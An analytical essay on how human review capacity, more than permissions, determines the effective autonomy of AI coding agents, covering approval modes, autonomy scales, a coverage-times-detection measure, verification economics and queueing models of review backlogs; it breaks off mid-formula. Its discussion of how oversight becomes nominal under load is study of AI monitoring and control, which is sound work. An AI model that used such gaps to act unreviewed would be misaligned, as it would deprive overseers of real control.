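# Human review capacity and the effective autonomy of AI agents

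## Permissions, review and what "autonomous" means for an agent

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps. Asked to fix a bug, a chatbot might only give advice, while an agent opens the file, changes a line, runs the program, reads the error message and changes the line again. Businesses also use agents to sort email and answer customers, but much of the activity is in software. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied almost a million tool calls (single uses of a tool) from its customers and found that nearly half were in software engineering.

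People limit what an agent does on its own mainly through permissions and review. Permissions define what the agent can technically do and whether it must ask first. For example, an agent may be allowed to read any file in a folder but have to ask before deleting one. In a review, a person examines the agent's action or product and can stop or change it. Descriptions of an agent's autonomy tend to rely on permissions, which are easy to look up. The amount of review is harder to see and may matter more.

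### One coding task, from instruction to merge

Suppose an online shop prints the wrong tax on some invoices, and a developer hands the bug to Copilot, the coding agent of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. A person can step in at each of these stages:

1. The developer writes an issue (a short description of the bug) and assigns it to the agent. The first control is simply the choice of what to delegate and how to word it.
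2. The agent sets up its own development environment and edits the code on a branch, a separate line of work that leaves the main version alone. It can reach only that one project, according to Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections*. The developer can follow the session log.
3. The changes go into a pull request, a proposed code change that people review before it joins the main code. In GitHub's announcement of the agent, it pushes work to a draft pull request as it goes. In the arrangement that Microsoft describes, it prepares the changes and leaves the person to open a pull request, ask for revisions or throw the work away.
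4. GitHub holds back the project's automated workflows, such as tests and builds, until a person has looked at the new code and clicked a button. Workflows can have access to passwords and other secrets.
5. Reviewers read the changes, comment on them, send them back or edit the branch themselves. If the project requires approvals, the approval of the developer who asked for the work does not count, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, and somebody else has to give one.
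6. Somebody merges the pull request, and the shop's invoices change.

Administrators can change several of these checkpoints in the settings. They can let the workflows run without approval, according to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026). Since September 2026, they can also let an approval from Copilot's own code review count toward the required number, though this option is off by default, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). If a project requires one approval and an administrator enables both options, a change could be ready to merge without any person having read it.

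Agents that run on a developer's own machine can add checkpoints partway through a task. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a plan mode in which it reads the code, proposes a plan and waits for the developer's response. According to Anthropic's documentation, the developer can approve the plan and let the agent carry it out, approve it but review each edit, or send it back for more planning.

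### Approving, monitoring, inspecting

Behind these checkpoints are three arrangements, and most real deployments mix them.

Approval before each action is the strictest form of review on paper. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. This was the default until August 2026, when Anthropic began to replace it with an "auto mode" in which a second AI model vets the actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had been approving 97% of prompts, many probably by reflex. Approving every step also becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. In its study of tool calls, Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds, because the model that classified the calls sometimes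 counted human involvement where there was none.

Monitoring with the power to interrupt lets the agent run while a person watches. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes this kind of real-time oversight as the ability to halt, modify or override a single output before it does harm, such as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on a particular patient. Claude Code's users seem to shift toward monitoring as they gain experience. Newcomers let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rise from 5% to around 9% of turns, where a turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping. Anthropic plausibly interprets this as a sign of active monitoring, but also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction.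 An interruption shows that someone was watching that turn, but the interruption rate doesn't show whether anyone was watching the remaining 91% or so.

In the remaining arrangement, a person inspects the finished work and perhaps a log of how the agent produced it. This suits a pull request, because the code has not yet taken effect and the reviewer can run it to see whether it works, but an email to a customer takes effect once it is sent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that review afterwards is insufficient for irreversible actions, such as payments, messages to outsiders or changes to a live database, wherever the remaining risk to health, safety or fundamental rights is unacceptable, and that such actions need a confirmation prompt or, where possible, an undo. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of its customers' tool calls looked irreversible, which suggests that inspection at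 the end could work for most of what agents now do, though the figure is weaker evidence about fields that have barely begun to use them.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) would shift the emphasis from isolated outputs to the system's behaviour while it runs, giving reviewers live access to logs and perhaps the authority to suspend the system. It acknowledges that this is practical only with automation, so reviewers would depend on software to select what they examine.

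### What makes a check real

A recorded approval doesn't show that anyone checked the work. To catch a mistake in the invoice fix, a reviewer needs evidence of what changed and which tests ran, time to go through it, enough knowledge of the code and the tax rules to recognise an error, and the power to block the fix.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, derive a similar list from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk. On their definition a person oversees a system effectively if and only if he or she has four things:

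- causal power, meaning the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects
- epistemic access, meaning sufficient knowledge of the situation and of what would help
- self-control, meaning the ability to choose a course of action and follow through
- fitting intentions, meaning that he or she wants to reduce the risk

Causal power does not include what the authors call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or an organisation that ignores the overseer's decisions by default. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving people the authority to roll back an agent's actions as well as stop them, since otherwise they can approve but not meaningfully intervene.

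Time and competence are not listed among the four conditions because they affect whether those conditions are met. A person with a few seconds to respond may not learn enough to judge, and one with a split second may not even manage to press the button. A competent reviewer is more likely to know what to do and to do it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes that if a decision must be made faster than a competent reviewer can make it, the organisation should keep the action out of the approval queue and treat it as something the machine does by itself within set limits. That seems right, if only because it stops an organisation from claiming a check that nobody could perform.

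The condition about intentions is easy to overlook in an office. A developer whose own deadline depends on the merge may have the time and knowledge to review it properly and still not look for problems. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that appear to provide control while a person in the loop lacks the time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentives to exercise it. Sterz and colleagues treat the effectiveness of oversight as a matter of degree, so it makes sense to ask how much a given check catches, as well as whether it exists.

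### How people grade autonomy

Engineers have ranked machines by autonomy for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea equipment, and the levels of driving automation are a later example. Scales for AI use different criteria. One scale in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, ranks systems by the range of work they do, from a single automated task to all tasks without oversight or control.

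*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks agents on five levels by the role left to the user. It illustrates each level with the same request for a research report on the use of generative AI in the United States.

| Level | User's role | How the work on the report goes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and runs the project; the agent suggests search terms or summarises a document on request |
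| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent divide the tasks; the user can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work; the user gives feedback and preferences but cannot take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or needs sign-off on a consequential step |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything; the user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch |

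Autonomy here means the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. It is separate from capability, since a very capable agent may still have to consult its user before every step. It is also separate from agency, used here to mean the capacity to act intentionally, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day unwatched has low agency and high autonomy, while an agent that has many tools but keeps asking for feedback has high agency and low autonomy.

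Feng and colleagues propose finding an agent's level by running it on a set of tasks without help, then adding user involvement round by round until it succeeds often enough. This measures how much involvement the agent needs to finish the work, but not whether the person involved would notice a mistake. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, score an agent's impact and oversight from the code that runs it, without running the agent. That is cheaper and safer than watching the agent work, but the code can show only that an approval step exists, not what the approver does there.

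An autonomy scale can put two agents on the same level even when one has an attentive approver and the other has someone who approves requests without reviewing them. Feng and colleagues list how to avoid "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open questions at level 4. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) go further in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, arguing that formal accounts of the user's changing role leave out the cognitive demands of each change. An approver has to assess every decision as an expert would, keep track of a plan with many steps and remember what the agent has already done. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) concludes that if the approvals are pro forma, the agent's actual level is higher than its configuration or policy indicates.

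The scales are still useful for describing autonomy as a design decision, which is what Feng and colleagues set out to do. But Anthropic treats autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment, shaped by the model, how the user oversees it and the product. On this view, design only partly determines how autonomous an agent is.

### The claim, and a number for it

The claim examined here is that an agent's autonomy in practice depends more on how much of its output people can check than on the permissions it holds. Review capacity is the amount of output the available reviewers can examine in a given time at a stated detection rate.

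Testing the claim takes some measure of autonomy that permissions don't fix in advance. One candidate has two parts. Coverage, *c*, is the share of faulty output that reaches a reviewer at all. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of faults that a reviewer catches in the output he or she examines. Review stops a fault only if the fault reaches a reviewer and the reviewer catches it, so the share it stops is *c* × *d*, and the share that gets through is

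effective autonomy = 1 − *c* × *d*.

This is a working measure for this discussion, not a standard one. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) uses a similar formula, in which *V* outputs with an error probability of *p* leave *Vp*(1 − *d*) undetected errors when review catches a fraction *d* of errors. That formula assumes that every output is reviewed. If only a fraction *c* of outputs is reviewed, the number becomes *Vp*(1 − *cd*).

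In an invented example, two companies each run an agent with the same permissions. Both agents may edit files, run tests and open pull requests, but neither may merge without a person's approval, which puts both somewhere around level 4. At the first company, approvers read 90% of the faulty changes and catch 70% of the faults in them, so review stops 63% of the faults (0.9 × 0.7) and 37% pass. At the second, approvers accept most changes without reading them. They read only 30% of the faulty ones, in a hurry, and catch 40% of the faults in those, so review stops 12% and 88% pass. If each agent produces 1,000 changes a month and 5% of them are faulty, 18 or 19 faults a month get into the first company's code and 44 into the second's.

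Even if better reviewers at the second company caught every fault in the changes they read, 70% of faults would still get through in the changes that nobody opened.

Coverage measures the share of faults a reviewer sees, not the share of output they read. A reviewer who reads 30% of the changes at random will see about 30% of the faults, but one who knows where faults are likely might see 60% with the same effort. The measure also gives a misspelt label the same weight as a leaked customer database, and it doesn't account for how often the agent makes mistakes. An agent that rarely makes mistakes and that nobody reviews would score 1, the maximum, but might still be reasonable to run, because a high score means only that the outcome depends on the agent being right.

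Effective autonomy can also differ from autonomy in the ordinary sense. A level 1 assistant plans nothing and starts nothing, but it scores 1 as well if its user accepts every suggestion unread. Feng and colleagues would correctly describe its design as barely autonomous, even though its mistakes still take effect without review.

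## The argument that review, not permission, sets autonomy

Two agents with the same permissions can differ widely in how many of their faults get through. The argument that review capacity explains the difference, and explains more of it as agents produce more, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A right to approve an agent's output constrains the agent only if somebody can examine that output.
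2. Agents' output grows faster than the human attention available to examine it.
3. When output outgrows attention, organisations let the excess through instead of holding it back.
4. So beyond some volume, an agent that formally needs approval is in fact unsupervised.

According to *Flow-by-Flow*, substantive review is possible only if *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of outputs that need review in a given period, *L* is the number of hours each takes to review properly, and *C* is the total number of hours reviewers have in that period.

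Suppose five reviewers each have eight hours a week for review and need half an hour per change, so they can review 80 changes a week. They pick changes at random, catch 70% of the faults in what they read, and let the rest through unread. At 80 changes a week, 30% of faults get through. If the agent's output doubles to 160 while its permissions stay the same, the reviewers read half the changes and 65% of faults get through. At 800 changes, 93% get through. Once the work exceeds the available hours, effective autonomy is 1 − *d* × *C* / (*V* × *L*), where *d* is the share of faults caught in reviewed changes, *C* is the weekly review hours, *V* is the number of changes a week, and *L* is the hours needed per change. This approaches 1 as *V* grows.

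### Testing the premises

The arithmetic is sound, so the argument depends on its premises. One premise concerns unexamined approvals. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how oversight and other safeguards might fail, concludes that approval becomes "largely formal" when the reviewer lacks the means for a real check. "Largely" seems right, because an approver who can't judge the code can still refuse a whole category of request, such as any change to the payment system. The agent also has to wait for approval, and the organisation has someone to hold responsible. But none of this catches a wrong tax rate on an invoice, so the premise holds for faults that only examination would reveal.

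Approval without real review can also do harm. Johann Laux, speaking on a podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute (2026), cited studies in which people trusted an AI system more when told a human was in the loop. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) recommends that rules require a demonstrated ability to override the system, not just a reviewer's presence.

A company can increase AI output by starting more agents, and it can increase human attention through hiring, training and better tools. *Flow-by-Flow* accepts that these measures raise *C*, but its premise about growth is that AI output can grow faster. Actual output may grow more slowly than it could, because agents produce only what people set them to produce. The premise would fail if reviewing each item became much quicker, or if most of the extra output were throwaway work that needed no review. Whether it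 holds depends on the workplace, and the best way to test it is with records from software firms.

The conclusion depends on the easily missed premise that organisations let the excess through. If a project requires an approval and reviewers refuse to approve what they haven't read, the extra pull requests wait, and the agent becomes less useful but no more autonomous.

There is some reason to expect organisations to let work through unreviewed. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that effective oversight can be expensive enough to undermine the main attraction of agents, their ability to work without people. Some teams have deliberately stopped reading code. In *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny's Podcast*, the programmer Simon Willison describes how the company StrongDM adopted a rule that nobody reads the code. These sources provide only an incentive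 and an anecdote, but economics offers a more general account of why firms would deploy work that nobody has checked.

### The cost of doing and the cost of checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model the economy as a long row of tasks, each with two costs. The cost to automate a task falls as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, and an agent takes the task over once that cost drops below a person's wage. The other cost is

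cost to verify = wage × feedback delay ÷ experience.

The feedback delay is the time it takes to learn the true outcome, which is milliseconds for an error that a compiler catches and years for a venture capital investment. Experience shortens the delay because experts can often foresee how something will turn out. People can afford to verify a task if checking it costs less than the budget, which is the most that anyone will pay for the check.

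Verification in this sense is broader than review. An investor may read a proposal in an afternoon but remain accountable for the decision for years, and the model's cost of verification includes those years.

The "Measurability Gap" is the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify. If agents can do 50% of tasks cheaply and people can afford to verify 40%, the gap is 10 points. In the simplified version of the model, doubling computing power doubles the agents' share, up to a maximum of 100%, so the gap would grow to 60 points if people could still afford to verify only 40%.

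The authors point out that the gap can understate the problem because it subtracts tasks that people can verify but agents can't yet do. If half of the verifiable 40% were tasks of that kind, the tasks that agents could do cheaply but nobody could afford to verify would make up 30% of all tasks. The authors call this the "Runaway Risk Zone".

The cost to verify changes slowly and may even rise. Junior staff learn to judge work by doing its routine parts, which agents are taking over. In the simplified model, halving the time people spend practising eventually halves their experience, which doubles the cost of verifying everything unless simulated practice replaces the lost practice. Experts' wages may also rise faster than the speed at which they verify work. When experts correct an agent, their corrections become training data that makes the next agent cheaper.

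In the model, a firm weighs the cost of verification against the part of the damage it will have to pay for, so it may deploy unverified work when others bear the rest. In an invented example, a review costs $50, 5% of changes are faulty, reviewers catch 70% of the faults, and each fault they miss does $2,000 of damage. On average, each review prevents $70 of damage, so it is worth doing. But if customers bear half the damage, the review saves the firm only $35, and the firm does better by skipping it. As the firm's share of the damage approaches zero, its verification budget falls to the bare minimum.

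Volume alone does not have this effect. The model implies that, other things equal, a firm running more agents should spend more on verification, because more of its money is at stake. So the premise that organisations let the excess through is most plausible where the harm falls on outsiders or arrives late, and less plausible where the firm itself is harmed quickly, as when a bug takes down its own website the same day.

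The paper calls the resulting damage a "Trojan Horse" externality, because unverified work can pass every visible test. One of its examples is a codebase that passes its functional tests but contains a vulnerability deep in its dependencies. The paper measures the damage by multiplying the volume of agents' work, the share that nobody reliably verifies, and how far agents have drifted from what people intended. This resembles the earlier count of undetected faults, *Vp*(1 − *cd*), with drift in place of the error rate.

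The model is limited as evidence, though. Farsight's *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives* describes the paper as an economic model, a scenario, a warning and a set of recommendations. The paper cites studies of employment and AI use, but its core model derives its results from assumed relationships, not from measured costs of automating and checking. The model also treats the wage and the verification budget as fixed, although a shortage of checkers would probably raise their pay and draw more people into the job.

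The widening gap is also partly built into the model. Computing power lowers the cost to automate but has no direct effect on the cost of human verification, so more of it can only widen the gap between the two. Machine checking would link the two costs, but the paper assumes, without measuring the size of the effect, that a machine checker shares the agent's blind spots and makes drift much worse. The model therefore shows how review could fall behind and why a firm might accept that, but not how far this has happened.

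### The reviewer as bottleneck

Programmers had a practical version of the argument before economists did. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former director of AI at Tesla, presented it to students at a startup event in San Francisco in 2025. His talk, *Software Is Changing (Again)*, describes working with AI as a loop in which the machine generates and the person verifies, and the aim is to speed up the loop as much as possible. He said that an agent that instantly produces a 1,000-line change doesn't help much, because he remains the bottleneck and still has to make sure that the change does the right thing and introduces no bugs or security problems.

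He offered two remedies. The first is to speed up verification with better displays. Reading text takes effort, but a programmer can quickly take in a change displayed with deleted lines in red and new ones in green. The second is to keep the AI "on the leash" by asking for small, concrete pieces of work, because a vague request is more likely to produce something that fails verification, and then the loop has to start again.

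Karpathy also described an "autonomy slider", using the code editor Cursor as his example. The programmer can accept suggestions while typing, ask for a change to a selected passage or a whole file, or let the agent work freely across the entire project. Each step up the slider permits the agent to do more and tends to give the reviewer more to check at once.

Karpathy's own practice soon changed. He called agents "slop" in October 2025 and had reversed his view two months later, according to podcast host Robert Wiblin. Ma's *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn't written a line of code in months* (2026) covers an interview Karpathy gave in March 2026. In the transcript, Versolexis' *Andrej Karpathy on Code Agents, AutoResearch, and the Loopy Era of AI*, interviewer Sarah Guo suggests that anyone who isn't limited by their budget for tokens (the units of text that models process) is the bottleneck.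 Karpathy agrees and adds that he feels nervous when part of his subscription goes unused.

In 2025 Karpathy had limited the agent's output to what he could check. By 2026 he wanted to take himself out of the loop, at least where a number could be used to judge the result. tmfnk's notes on the interview, *Andrej Karpathy on Code Agents, AutoResearch, and the AI Psychosis*, describe the purest case, in which a person sets up a verifiable metric and a space to search, then leaves the agent to run. Many qualities of code have no such metric. When Karpathy does look at the code, he finds that "it works, but it's just really gross," as quoted in Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*.

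A programmer who can't review everything an agent does can either give the agent less to do or check less of its work. Only checking less makes the agent more autonomous.

### Permissions and the worst case

One objection is that permissions limit the damage an agent can do, however little anyone reviews its work. For example, one unchecked agent might only be able to read a company's files and answer questions about them, while another can deploy code to the company's live website. Both score 1 on effective autonomy, but the read-only agent can at worst mislead its user or show someone a file they shouldn't see, and the other can take the site down.

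The objection is correct, so autonomy has at least two dimensions. One is reach, or what the agent can affect, which depends on its permissions. The other is the unchecked share, 1 − *c* × *d*. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* also scores agents' impact and oversight separately.

| | Review catches most faults | Most faults get through |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow reach | An analyst checks the agent's answers against the files | The analyst pastes answers into a report unread, and the report may be wrong |
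| Wide reach | An engineer inspects and tests each release before it goes live | Releases go live uninspected, and one fault can take the site down |

Permissions can also reduce the amount of review an agent needs. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes that an agent do routine work freely within a declared "envelope" and stop for human review at specified actions. The software coordinating the agents can also call for a review if it detects unusual behaviour or rising costs. If a company arranges permissions so that 900 of an agent's 1,000 daily actions can do no harm, its reviewers have only the other 100 to examine. This lowers *V* in the inequality and leaves *C* unchanged.

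Permissions can only be tightened so far, because an agent has to affect something to be useful. A coding agent assigned to fix invoicing software, for example, fixes nothing if its changes never merge. Once an agent has only the access its job requires, tightening its permissions further would stop it doing the job, so people can only vary how much of its work they check. The claim about review therefore holds best for agents with similar access. The difference in permissions may easily matter more when comparing a read-only agent with one that can deploy.

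### Being able to step in

Anthropic argues that effective oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters, and it objects to using approval as the test. Its main evidence is its study of Claude Code, in which experienced users auto-approve more often than newcomers but also interrupt more often. It warns that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

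The same study, which covers late 2025 and early 2026, found that the median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed. But turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January, before declining somewhat. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements may also have contributed.

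Claude also stopped itself to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. These questions can show a person where the agent is unsure, but they don't help with mistakes the agent is confident about.

Anthropic concludes that there was a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. For comparison, it cites METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, which estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours about half the time. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison is loose, because METR's figure is the time a human would need and the length of a turn is the time the agent ran.

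One would expect an overhang if people were limiting agents to what they could supervise. It would also appear if people were just cautious or had short tasks to do, and the study can't separate these explanations.

Most of this is consistent with the argument from review capacity. Watching an agent and stepping in is a form of review, and probably a more efficient one than clicking through hundreds of prompts. But it works only if the person notices that something is wrong. The Internet Society's *The Limits of Human Oversight in the Age of AI Agents* (2026), a webinar announcement, says that approval prompts and pause buttons help only when users can recognise a mistake and intervene before the consequences spread. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, warns that small mistakes can cascade because agents act quickly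 and across many systems.

Anthropic's figures don't show how often users notice that Claude needs help. In its sample of interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, while others happened because Claude was slow or users wanted to take the next step themselves. If that share also holds for experienced users, who interrupt around 9% of turns, they step in with context or corrections in about 3% of turns. That could be excellent supervision if only 3% of turns needed it, but poor supervision if 15% did. Anthropic also notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can run and compare the results before release.

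### What a good record rests on

Another objection is that people should check an agent's work less once it has proved reliable. The earlier example of two invented companies supports this. The company with careful reviewers handled 1,000 changes a month, 5% of them faulty, and still let 18 or 19 faults into its code. If the agent's fault rate had been 0.5%, only five faults would have got in without any review.

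The fault rate is hard to know because, as *Flow-by-Flow* points out, institutions see only the errors they detect. The careful company finds 31 or 32 faults a month, so its agent appears to have a fault rate of about 3%. The careless company finds six and would put the rate at 0.6%. The agents are equally bad, but the one with the worse reviewers has the better record, at least until the missed faults cause trouble. A company that relaxed its checks because of that record would find even fewer faults and might take this as a reason to relax them further.

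Some faults also take time to appear. Dubach recounts how an agent linked users' Stripe payment accounts to their Google accounts by matching email addresses, which worked until a user's two addresses differed. For such faults, months without an incident may mean only that the circumstances that trigger them haven't arisen. Charity Majors, an engineer quoted in Willison (2026), compares shipping code faster than engineers can read it to withdrawing from a trust account that took years to build.

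Anthropic reports that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. These figures may justify checking less, but Claude itself judged whether the tasks had succeeded, so they would be more persuasive if people had independently checked a sample.

A record also has to be long enough to show that an agent is reliable. In 2013, Karpathy rode around Palo Alto for half an hour in a Waymo car that needed no intervention, and he concluded that self-driving was imminent. Twelve years later, he still didn't consider the problem fully solved. Even if every change is checked perfectly, an agent with a true fault rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of making 300 changes in a row without a fault. Such a run would also be little evidence of how the agent would do on harder tasks.

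## What happens when output arrives faster than it can be reviewed

Comparing an agent's weekly output with its reviewers' weekly hours shows whether the reviewers can keep up, but not how long a change waits or what happens to the checking when they fall behind. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, helps with both. It uses the arrival rate λ, here the number of changes that come in for review each day, and the service rate μ, the number that reviewers can handle in a day. Utilisation is λ/μ. At a utilisation of 1 or more, the queue keeps growing.

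### A team that can review 30 changes a day

In an invented example, a company's agents can open pull requests but need a person's approval to merge them, and these permissions stay the same throughout. Five reviewers each have two hours a day for review. At 20 minutes per change, together they can review 30 changes a day.

The simplest model treats the five as a single reviewer working at their combined rate. The mean time from a change's arrival to the end of its review is then

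mean time in the system = 1/(μ − λ).

The formula assumes that changes arrive at random and independently of one another, at a steady average rate, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are very long. It also assumes that reviewers take changes in order of arrival, that nobody withdraws a change because of the wait, and that the queue has run long enough to settle, which happens only if λ is below μ.

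| Changes arriving per day | Utilisation | Mean time in the system | Mean number of changes in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 80% | a sixth of a working day | 4 |
| 28.5 | 95% | two thirds of a day | 19 |
| 29.7 | 99% | over three days | 99 |

The numbers in the last column follow from Little's law, *L* = λ*W*, where *L* is the mean number of items in a system, λ is the mean arrival rate, and *W* is the mean time each item spends there. Little published a proof in 1961 and looked back on it in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (2011). The law doesn't depend on the pattern of arrivals or the order of review, so a team can use it without accepting the rest of the model. If 12 pull requests are open on average and 24 arrive a day, each stays open for half a day on average.

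Between the first row and the last, the work grows by less than a quarter, but the delay grows twentyfold. This happens because reviewers who run out of changes on a quiet morning can't save that idle time for the backlog that forms on a busy afternoon. At 99% utilisation, they have almost no slack in which to clear it.

Treating five reviewers as one slightly understates the delays, because normally only one of them reviews each change. With five separate reviewers and otherwise the same assumptions, the delay at 24 arrivals is about a quarter of a day instead of a sixth. The difference hardly matters at 29.7 arrivals, where the delay is 3.4 days instead of 3.3.

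Uneven work also lengthens the wait. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model the review of AI output with a standard formula that allows for any spread of review times:

mean wait before review starts = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + *v*)/2 × mean review time,

where ρ is utilisation and *v* is the variance of review times divided by the square of their mean. The exponential distribution has *v* = 1. If every review took exactly 20 minutes, *v* would be 0 and the wait would halve.

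Agents may well produce work in bursts, for instance when a developer starts ten tasks in the evening and finds ten pull requests in the morning. An approximation for this case replaces the 1 in the formula with the same measure of spread, applied to the gaps between arrivals. If that measure is 4, the mean time in the system at 24 arrivals rises from a sixth of a day to more than a third. Bursts don't change the point at which the queue becomes unstable, but they lengthen delays as the queue approaches it.

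### Changes that come back

In practice, reviewers send some changes back and the agent's revisions join the queue again, so some changes need more than the one review assumed so far. If a quarter of reviewed changes come back on each pass, 24 new changes a day lead to 6 second reviews, 1.5 third reviews and so on, for a total of 24/0.75 = 32 reviews a day. The team can do 30, so these repeat reviews raise utilisation from 80% to 107% and the queue keeps growing, even though the agents produce no more new changes than before.

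The backlog builds slowly at first. Reviewers finish 30 reviews a day and send back 7.5 changes, so 22.5 changes leave the system while 24 new ones enter. After 20 working days, about 30 extra changes are waiting, which a manager could easily mistake for a busy period. Second reviews may be quicker than first ones. If they took half as long, the daily load would equal 28 full reviews and the queue would be stable, though at 93% utilisation.

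Rework gives reviewers an awkward incentive. The stricter they are, the more work they create for themselves, and the quickest way to shorten the queue is to approve a doubtful change. But the faults they let through can also create work later. Bartolucci and Vivo count both the time spent checking an AI draft and the time spent repairing any error that slips past:

human time per AI-assisted task = review time + chance that an error escapes × mean repair time.

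In one illustration, a person needs an hour on average to do a task by hand. Checking an AI draft takes half an hour, but 15% of the time the check misses an error that takes well over two hours to repair. The average time per task with AI is therefore 51 minutes, nine minutes less than by hand. But because the repairs are rare and long, *v* is 1.25, compared with 0.10 for manual work. Tasks therefore wait longer with AI than without it when the manual team would be busy less than about 76% of the time. The numbers are assumptions chosen to show the effect, not workplace measurements.

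The same calculation can make a team's use of AI look more efficient than it is if the team passes its faults on to others. When customers or another department deal with the failures, the repair time never appears in the reviewers' records. This resembles the economic argument that firms verify less when others bear the damage, except that here the same reviewers may end up bearing part of it.

### Sixty changes a day

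Now suppose the company starts more agents and 60 changes arrive each day, leaving rework aside. The reviewers still have 600 minutes.

The company could hire five more reviewers, which works for a single jump in output but helps less if output keeps growing. *Flow-by-Flow* calculates that when the review load grows by 30% a year and capacity is otherwise fixed, doubling capacity postpones overload by 2.6 years. If the load doubled every year, the delay would be one year. Without new reviewers, the team can let the backlog grow, release some changes unread, or spend less time reviewing each change.

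The backlog grows by 30 unreviewed changes each working day. After 20 working days, 600 changes are waiting, and a change submitted that day will wait another 20 working days for review. Every change that merges has still had a full review. If reviewers catch 70% of faults in 20 minutes, 30% get through, the same share as before the surge.

A team probably wouldn't let the queue keep growing for long, because code goes stale as the project around it changes, and people want the features they asked for. Developers might give the agents less to do, which would bring the queue back under control. Bartolucci and Vivo note that waiting can also add to the load, as when customers who get no answer ask again through another channel. A company can tell its own staff to start fewer agents, but *Flow-by-Flow* is mainly about institutions such as patent offices, which have much less control over how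 much arrives because anyone may submit.

Pan's *Your Review Queue Is Where the Autonomy Promise Goes to Die* gives a hypothetical example of a product whose volume grows tenfold in six months while its review team stays the same size. Items wait 72 hours, and tired reviewers then approve them in an average of eleven seconds each. The product's makers still say that a person reviews every action, but Pan calls this "functionally autonomous operation with a paperwork lag". Pan recommends tracking the ratio of arrivals to completions, because it rises above 1 as soon as the team falls behind, while average waiting times can look fine for some time afterwards.

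**Releasing without review** means the team reads 30 changes properly and approves the other 30 unread. If it chooses which ones to read at random and review catches 70% of faults, 65% of all faults pass (1 − 0.5 × 0.7), as in the earlier example where output doubled.

A company can also design software to send fewer cases to human reviewers when they are busy. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) models an AI system that decides clear cases itself and refers the rest to human experts. When the experts run short of time, the system refers fewer cases and accepts a higher error rate. This keeps the queue stable and is a sensible trade-off in some settings, but the amount of human control then depends on how busy people are.

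**Half the time per change.** The team reads all 60 changes for ten minutes each. Suppose reviewers catch 40% of faults in that time. Coverage is 100%, so 1 − 1 × 0.4 = 60% of faults pass. (At exactly ten minutes utilisation would be 1, so reviewers would have to go slightly faster to keep the queue stable. The same goes for reading exactly half the changes.)

Before the surge, 30% of faults got through review. Now 60% do if the team skims and 65% do if it skips some changes, even though the agents' permissions haven't changed. If 5% of changes are faulty, three faulty changes arrive each day, and the team lets through 1.8 by skimming or 1.95 by skipping. Suppose each takes two hours to repair, and the time comes from the reviewers' ten hours. Even with skimming, repairing the faults from one day's changes would take 3.6 hours of review time, so the next changes would get even less attention.

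### Skipping or skimming

Skimming is better in this example only because of the assumption that ten minutes of review catches 40% of faults. Halving the time per change lets reviewers cover twice as many changes, so skimming is better if ten minutes catches more than half of what 20 minutes catches. Here the break-even point is 35%. If ten minutes caught only 30% of faults, skimming would let through 70%, while skipping would let through 65%.

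Srivastava, Carli and colleagues (2010), in *Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues*, solved a general version of this problem for an operator watching surveillance camera feeds. The operator has *N* identical tasks and a total time *T*, and *f*(*t*) is the chance of a correct decision after *t* minutes. The best plan is to choose the number of tasks, *m*, that maximises

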